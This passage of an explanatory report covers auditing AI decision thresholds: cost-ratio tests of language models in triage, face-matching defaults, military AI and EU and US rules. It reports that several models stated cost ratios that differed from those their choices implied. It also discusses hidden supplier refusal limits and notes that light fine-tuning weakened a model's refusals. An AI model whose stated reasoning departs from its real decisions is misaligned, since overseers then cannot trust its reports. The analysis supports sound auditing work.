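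The auditor first records the default operating point by running cases with known answers through the exact product that people will use, without mentioning costs, and counting both kinds of error. A useful additional run tells the model that both errors are equally bad. When Liu and colleagues did this, all four of their models were less likely to answer HIGH than when the prompt didn't mention costs, so leaving out the costs is evidently not the same as setting them equal.

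Next, the auditor varies the stated costs in both directions. Liu and colleagues call this a mirror test, because the answers should move in opposite directions. A model that becomes more cautious in response to any large number would pass a one-sided test. Their companion coherence test checks, for each patient, whether the answers move in the right order as the cost ratio rises through five steps. Even the two larger models, with the best wording, got the order right on both sides for only 78% and 85% of patients. Both tests use the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, which many commercial services hide. An auditor without them can count changed answers instead, if the test includes enough borderline cases for answers to change.

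Neither test measures whether the answers change enough. To measure this, Yamin and colleagues compared each ratio stated in their triage prompts with the ratio implied by the model's decisions. They used 1,248 versions of the cases and eight prompts, so each configuration required nearly 10,000 decisions as well as the probability estimates. Software can easily handle this volume, but few hospitals have that many cases with answers that doctors have agreed on. However, comparing a model's decisions with its own probabilities doesn't require correct answers.

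The auditor then repeats the tests in different words, ideally those the site's own staff would use, and leaves out one of the costs to see whether the model detects the omission. In their work on small models, Yamin and colleagues replaced the sentence stating a cost with an irrelevant detail of about the same length. Otherwise a model could pass by detecting that the prompt was short.

Random variation can look like a response to any of these changes. Yamin and colleagues therefore calculated how far a probability would appear to move if the stakes had no effect on it. With σ_C for the spread of answers when costs are in the prompt and σ_A for the spread without them, and with the average of five answers as the baseline, the expected movement is

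$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

Here π is the mathematical constant. If both spreads are 10 percentage points, the floor is 8.7 points, so an auditor who saw an average movement of 9 points would have found almost nothing beyond the floor.

### Inferring costs from a model's choices

The most informative test recovers the cost ratio that a model is acting on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, adapted a technique that economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. As in the later triage study, they obtained each model's probability of disease and its decision in separate conversations, then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions, allowing for some randomness. If L(a) is the expected cost of option a according to the model's own probability,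 the chance of choosing it is

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L(a')}}$$

With two options, the model is equally likely to choose either when its probability equals the threshold 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. A model that switches from "healthy" to "ill" at around 20% therefore treats a miss as about 4 times as bad as a false alarm. The method can recover only such ratios, because doubling every cost has the same effect on the model's choices as halving their randomness.

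The researchers applied this method to four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. Models could also defer the decision, which had its own cost. The researchers then asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs reproduced the model's actual decisions.

| Model | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs it reported for the task |
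|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. But the gap is so wide for three of the models that asking a model for its cost ratio is clearly a poor substitute for observing its choices. The models' stated ratios tended to put the relative cost of a miss higher than their choices implied.

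An auditor can also use the inferred costs to forecast whether a new prompt will help. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's losses would fall if it perfectly adopted the costs in the prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model had actually adopted. The predictions therefore fell short mainly because models followed the instruction imperfectly. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. These rates are probably out of date, since the newer models in the triage study followed stated costs better, but the test works on any model that answers both questions.

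The method has trouble with a model that almost always defers, because the few decisions it does make give little evidence of how it weighs misses against false alarms. When the researchers put a probability in the prompt, the implied error costs changed substantially, so an audit should use the same prompt format as the finished product.

Adding random noise that moved the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. A consistent bias is more serious. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk whenever the true risk is 10%, and switches its decision at that estimate. The method gives a cost ratio of 4, but the ratio actually applied to patients is 9. The inferred ratio describes how a model acts on its own estimates, and working out the effect on patients requires cases with known outcomes.

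A site with local cases to review does not have to rely on the model to weigh costs. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians choose a target cost ratio and review a modest sample of these cases. Ordinary software then finds the cutoff on the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest total cost. This works even if the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, as long as they rank patients well and their relation to outcomes stays stable.

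Much of this testing may be impossible on closed products. A triage app may give advice without a probability, and its maker may change it during the audit. The version of ChatGPT Health in the original test is no longer available, so Yamin and colleagues used probabilities from the model it reportedly ran on. An auditor can still count errors on known cases and use the ratio of false to true flags as a lower limit on the implied cost ratio.

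### How long a wrong threshold can go unnoticed

A threshold that passes an audit can become wrong when the supplier updates the model. Creswell and colleagues note that most makers of tuberculosis software prefer to run it on their own servers, partly because upgrades are easier. A site should therefore store the version number with every score. It should also keep a set of cases with known outcomes and test each new version on them before adopting it. The comparison of three CAD4TB versions on the same X-rays used this method, and a site with enough stored positive cases could repeat it in a day.

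Testing on stored cases can't detect a change in the incoming data. Mia's recall rate in Scotland jumped after an upgrade to the X-ray machines, and tests on old images would have shown nothing wrong. Detecting a problem like that requires current cases and may take a long time.

Suppose a site screens 100 people a day with a model that should have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Something then makes one of these rates worse by 10 percentage points. For a standard statistical test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of positives needed to notice the fall in sensitivity is

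$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 86$$

By the same formula, the site needs 86 negatives to notice the rise in false positives.

| Base rate | People screened to find 86 positives | Days to detect the fall in sensitivity | Days to detect the rise in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 9 | 1 |
| 1% | 8,600 | 86 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 86,000 | 860 | 1 |

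At the lowest base rate, a site open 250 days a year would take more than three years to detect the missed cases, even if it gave everyone it screened a definitive test. If it tested only the people it flagged, it would never detect them. Monitoring the share of people flagged would not help either, because the fall in sensitivity would lower that share only from 10.08% to 10.07%.

Although detection is slow, a single site would miss only about 9 extra cases before the test was likely to reveal the problem, whatever the base rate. But a hundred sites may be running the same product, and together they would miss about 900. If those sites pooled their results, they could detect a shared fault in about 9 days instead of 860. Pooling would not reveal a fault confined to one site, such as one caused by an unusual X-ray machine, so each site would still need to check some of its own unflagged cases.

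## Who should set the threshold, and what the rules require

An audit can show that a threshold doesn't suit its setting, but somebody still has to choose a new one. That could be the developer, the organisation that uses the model or the people its errors affect. Some critics argue that certain models shouldn't be used in certain settings, whatever their threshold.

### One threshold for every customer

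A developer who fixes a single threshold can test exactly what customers will use. A sensitivity of 90% applies only to the model at the threshold where it was measured, so a hospital that moves the threshold can no longer rely on the developer's evidence. Few sites can replace that evidence. A tuberculosis programme, for example, may have to screen tens of thousands of people to measure its own sensitivity. A shared threshold also makes it easier for sites to pool results and find a common fault, and it prevents managers from adjusting the threshold to make their departments look better.

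This argument fails if scores change from place to place, as Mia's did in Scotland. A developer could then fix a procedure instead of a number, so that every site runs the model silently and picks the threshold, if one exists, that gives an agreed sensitivity and false-positive rate. But standardising the error rates lets the implied cost ratio vary with the base rate, without anybody choosing it. In the worked example, the same operating point implied a cost ratio of 9 at the specialist clinic and 999 in mass screening.

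### A threshold for each site

Staff at the site know what happens after a case is flagged, how many cases they can handle and roughly how common the condition is. The Manila tuberculosis team used all three to choose a threshold well below the manufacturer's recommendation.

However, a site may not bear all the harm its mistakes cause. Suppose a tuberculosis test costs $10 and a programme will pay $500 to find a case. Finding that case is worth $5,000 to the whole community, because an untreated patient infects others. Dividing the price of the test by the value of finding a case gives the lowest chance of disease at which testing is worthwhile, which is 2% for the programme and 0.2% for the community. Both thresholds are calculated correctly, but only the community's reflects the harm to people who would catch the disease.

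Local tuning can also hide a poor model. After a threshold reset, Zhang and colleagues' safety probes met their false-positive target but still missed most unsafe requests. Someone whose managers track the number of alerts can raise the threshold until the complaints stop. A site could guard against both problems by reporting its false-positive and false-negative rates before and after each change, measured on cases it didn't use to choose the threshold. It would then have to pay to look for missed cases, which is the expense that sites most often avoid.

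A local threshold isn't necessarily fair to local people. Meta set a lower threshold for comments from the Palestinian territories, and the commenters had no say in it.

### Patients who disagree about errors

A threshold built into a diagnostic product applies the same weighting of the two errors to every patient. In the earlier example of blood thinners, two patients with the same 2% risk of another clot should make opposite choices, because one fears a clot far more than the other does. Software that answers only "treat" or "don't treat" gives one of them the wrong advice, however accurate its estimate of the risk. Neither local recalibration nor a survey of average preferences can solve this, because patients at the same clinic may weigh the errors differently.

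When a doctor has time to discuss a decision with a patient, the software should show the probability and the doctor should ask which error the patient fears more. A sepsis alert has to sound before anyone can ask, and a screening programme can't interview thousands of people before reading their X-rays. Other people may also have a stake in the threshold. A missed case of tuberculosis harms the patient's family, and a decision about a hateful comment affects both its author and its target. A suspect in a police search would prefer a threshold too high for anyone to be identified.

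As a compromise, the service could set a low threshold for a minor next step and leave the serious decision to the patient. For example, a breast-screening service would choose whom to recall, and each recalled woman would decide whether to have a biopsy after hearing her risk. This requires a locally calibrated score that the doctor can see, so it isn't possible with a product that returns only flags.

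### Amazon's default of 80%

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, by searching 25,000 arrest photos for the face of every member of Congress. It used Amazon's default threshold, a similarity score of 80%. The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that the software wrongly matched 28 members and that the test cost $12.33.

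Amazon blamed the false matches in the ACLU's test on the 80% confidence threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who found 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but told police to use at least 95%. An Amazon blog post recommended 99% for police, according to an extract in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon also reran the test at that threshold on a larger set of faces and reported no misidentifications. The ACLU replied that Amazon set one default for every use, never asked customers how they planned to use the service, and showed the same 80% on its website as a setting for verifying users by their faces.

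The number of photos explains much of the disagreement. With 535 members and 25,000 photos, the ACLU's test involved about 13 million comparisons, so its 28 wrong matches amount to about 2 per million. That rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but the software compared each member with 25,000 faces and wrongly matched about 5% of members. If errors were independent, a search of a million photos at this rate would produce at least one wrong match for nearly nine people in ten. As the database grows, true matches make up a smaller share of comparisons, so a threshold that works for verification can fail badly in a search.

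A stricter threshold reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Amazon Web Services' guide *Rekognition face matching* reports an outside test at a threshold of 95, in which the highest false match rate for any demographic group was about 1.2 per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 25,000 photos would return a false match about 3% of the time.

Neither side's test measured the full trade-off. The ACLU counted only false positives, and Amazon's report of zero misidentifications doesn't show how many true matches its stricter setting would lose. If Amazon searched for the same 535 people, zero errors is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The ACLU's results suggest that the same threshold produced different error rates for different groups. People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, so about 10% of them were wrongly matched,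 compared with 4% of other members.

Amazon's advice to police was inconsistent. *About-Face*, a timeline from the US government watchdog POGO, notes that before the ACLU's test Amazon had published an example with a police client that used an 85% threshold. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the only known police customer, told Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold. According to POGO, Amazon helped design the office's system, which always displayed the five closest faces. If the person isn't in the database, all five are false positives.

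An Amazon executive defended the practice by saying that officers review every lead. This is a reasonable argument, because a wrong face that a detective checks and rejects does far less harm than a wrongful arrest. But it assumes that detectives reject the wrong faces, and POGO gives no figures on that. Amazon had let the site choose the threshold, but the site had not chosen one.

AWS's default similarity threshold for comparing faces is still 80%, according to its *Comparing faces in images*, and most of the sample programs on that page use 70. AWS has suspended police use of face matching in criminal investigations. In its guide, it tells other customers that a false match and a missed one may not be equally serious, and that they should test thresholds on their own labelled pairs of images. A programmer can copy the sample code without weighing those errors or testing the threshold.

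AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that government could specify the confidence level for police. A legal minimum of 99 would be hard to apply across products, because a similarity score isn't a probability and each supplier can define its own scale. An update could also change what 99 means, as updates to CAD4TB did for tuberculosis scores. A limit on wrong matches per search, measured on a database of realistic size, would avoid both problems.

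### Models that should not cross over

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, examine the military use of commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They focus on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and conclude that it "may be necessary to insulate military AI systems" from these models. Their main reasons are risks that changing a threshold would not fix. Developers train the models on personal data that they can't or won't remove, and an enemy could use that data to find and target people. Attackers can extract training data by sending a model questions, and a military system built on a widely available model inherits its weaknesses.

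Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and society's institutions should decide whether to accept them. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide whether to accept them, and that talk of an arms race with China is pushing armed forces to adopt systems that would fail established safety standards.

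Starr's work also shows a limit of the threshold rule. In one of the value systems Starr described, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. The rule adds up errors using a single cost ratio, so it treats 100 false alarms as equally bad whether they fall on 100 people or all on one person.

The claim that military adoption weakens safety thresholds rests mainly on history and policy analysis. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey) adds some more recent evidence. The tests that companies use to decide whether a language model is safe to sell don't cover the law of war or military decision support, yet American forces used such models in Iran to identify and rank targets. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. This left fewer people to check targeting for risks to civilians, but it doesn't show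 that adopting AI lowered standards.

Supporters of adoption argue that AI gives officers better intelligence and makes strikes more precise. Keeping AI out also leaves human errors in place. The crew of the Vincennes misread data that the ship's computer had recorded correctly. In a report that Shoker and Dorsey discuss, the Pentagon says an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, staff could check about 33 times as much information in the same time.

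Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that commanders could use the time saved to strike faster. Greater precision wouldn't guarantee fewer wrongful strikes either. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but tripled the number of strikes, wrongful strikes would rise by half. The dispute is largely about the burden of proof. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. Without published error rates for targeting, that demand is easier to defend than a general promise of precision. The case for exclusion is weaker for low-stakes military work, such as summarising a maintenance manual, unless the security risks alone justify exclusion.

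### Limits set by the supplier

A supplier can impose its own limits on use through a contract or the model's refusals. In February 2026, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a public confrontation over who decides such limits. A supplier knows what it has tested, and it has an ordinary right not to sell a product for a use it thinks dangerous or wrong. But it can't see the circumstances of each mission, and voters didn't choose it. Starr's principle counts against a company that changes society's limits, whether it tightens or loosens them.

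A company that openly declines a sale leaves the armed force free to buy or build something else. A hidden limit is harder to justify, because soldiers may discover it only when the model refuses a request, and no one outside the company can tell a deliberate rule from a leftover civilian default. A supplier that wants a limit should therefore state it in the contract, so that the customer can test for it. Shoker and Dorsey add that companies' public "red lines" set a low standard, because they concentrate on extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons, and leave out the tools that already help officers choose targets.

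### The European Union's AI Act

Three sets of rules deal with changes to an AI system or its use, but none expressly requires anyone to disclose the cost ratio or base rate behind a threshold.

| Rules | Change that brings new duties | What the next user should learn | Cost ratio | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | New high-risk purpose, substantial modification or rebranding | Purpose, accuracy and known limitations | Not required | Not required as such |
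| US medical device rules | New intended use, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Directions for use, usually with test results | Not required | Not required in general, though test results may reveal it |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Substantially different software, mission, targets or environment | Training and operating procedures | Not required | Not required |

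The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. The duties are heaviest for high-risk uses, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, include sorting job applications and identifying people remotely by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a user becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

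A 2026 amendment then requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that forbids police use might therefore not have to give any documents to a police force that ignored the ban, and that force would have the least information about the threshold.

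A hospital that uses breast-screening software for breast screening hasn't changed the software's purpose, even if the patients and X-ray machines are new. The hospital remains a deployer and has to rely on the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A different base rate is arguably one of those circumstances. *Article 15* requires the provider to declare the accuracy metrics, but a provider could still declare a positive predictive value of 50% without adding that 10% of the test patients were ill.

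The Act's rules on technical documentation come closer, because a provider must record its main design choices, its assumptions and certain trade-offs. Deployers normally can't see that file, though regulators can, and a system that was never high-risk may not have one. One line in the instructions would serve deployers better. For the clinic in the worked example, it could read: "Threshold 0.10, chosen where 10% of patients were ill and a miss counted as 9 false alarms."

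The EU AI Act doesn't say who is responsible when a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model, so the European Commission set out a test in its 2025 guidelines. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company can become the provider of a new model if its changes use a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Computing power is a poor guide to whether the balance of errors has changed, because light fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals in the RefusalGuard experiments.

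Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law that set these dates appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). By October, the standards bodies had published only one supporting standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Office could still use them to ask providers to explain how they chose a threshold.

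### American rules for devices and weapons

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use. The manufacturer generally has to return to the agency before making a major change to that use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each change, how it will test the change and what could go wrong. Such a plan could cover local recalibration by a validated procedure, with limits on how far each hospital may move the threshold.

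The manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose. But doctors may generally use a device for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed, and the manufacturer need not have tested the device's threshold for that purpose. In 2024 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published nonbinding principles that encourage manufacturers to explain a device's performance and limitations.

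The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Pentagon revised its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires developers to test these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to make unintended engagements unlikely. Senior officials must also approve some weapons, and must review them again if their software, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what was approved. As written, the directive addresses redeployment more directly than the European rules, because a new environment alone can require a new review.

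The directive waives the senior review for supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, a group that probably includes Patriot. Because it applies to weapon systems, it also may not cover software such as Maven that suggests targets to officers. Even when a review takes place, the directive doesn't require officials to ask how many friendly aircraft the designers expected for each missile, or how many they were prepared to hit.
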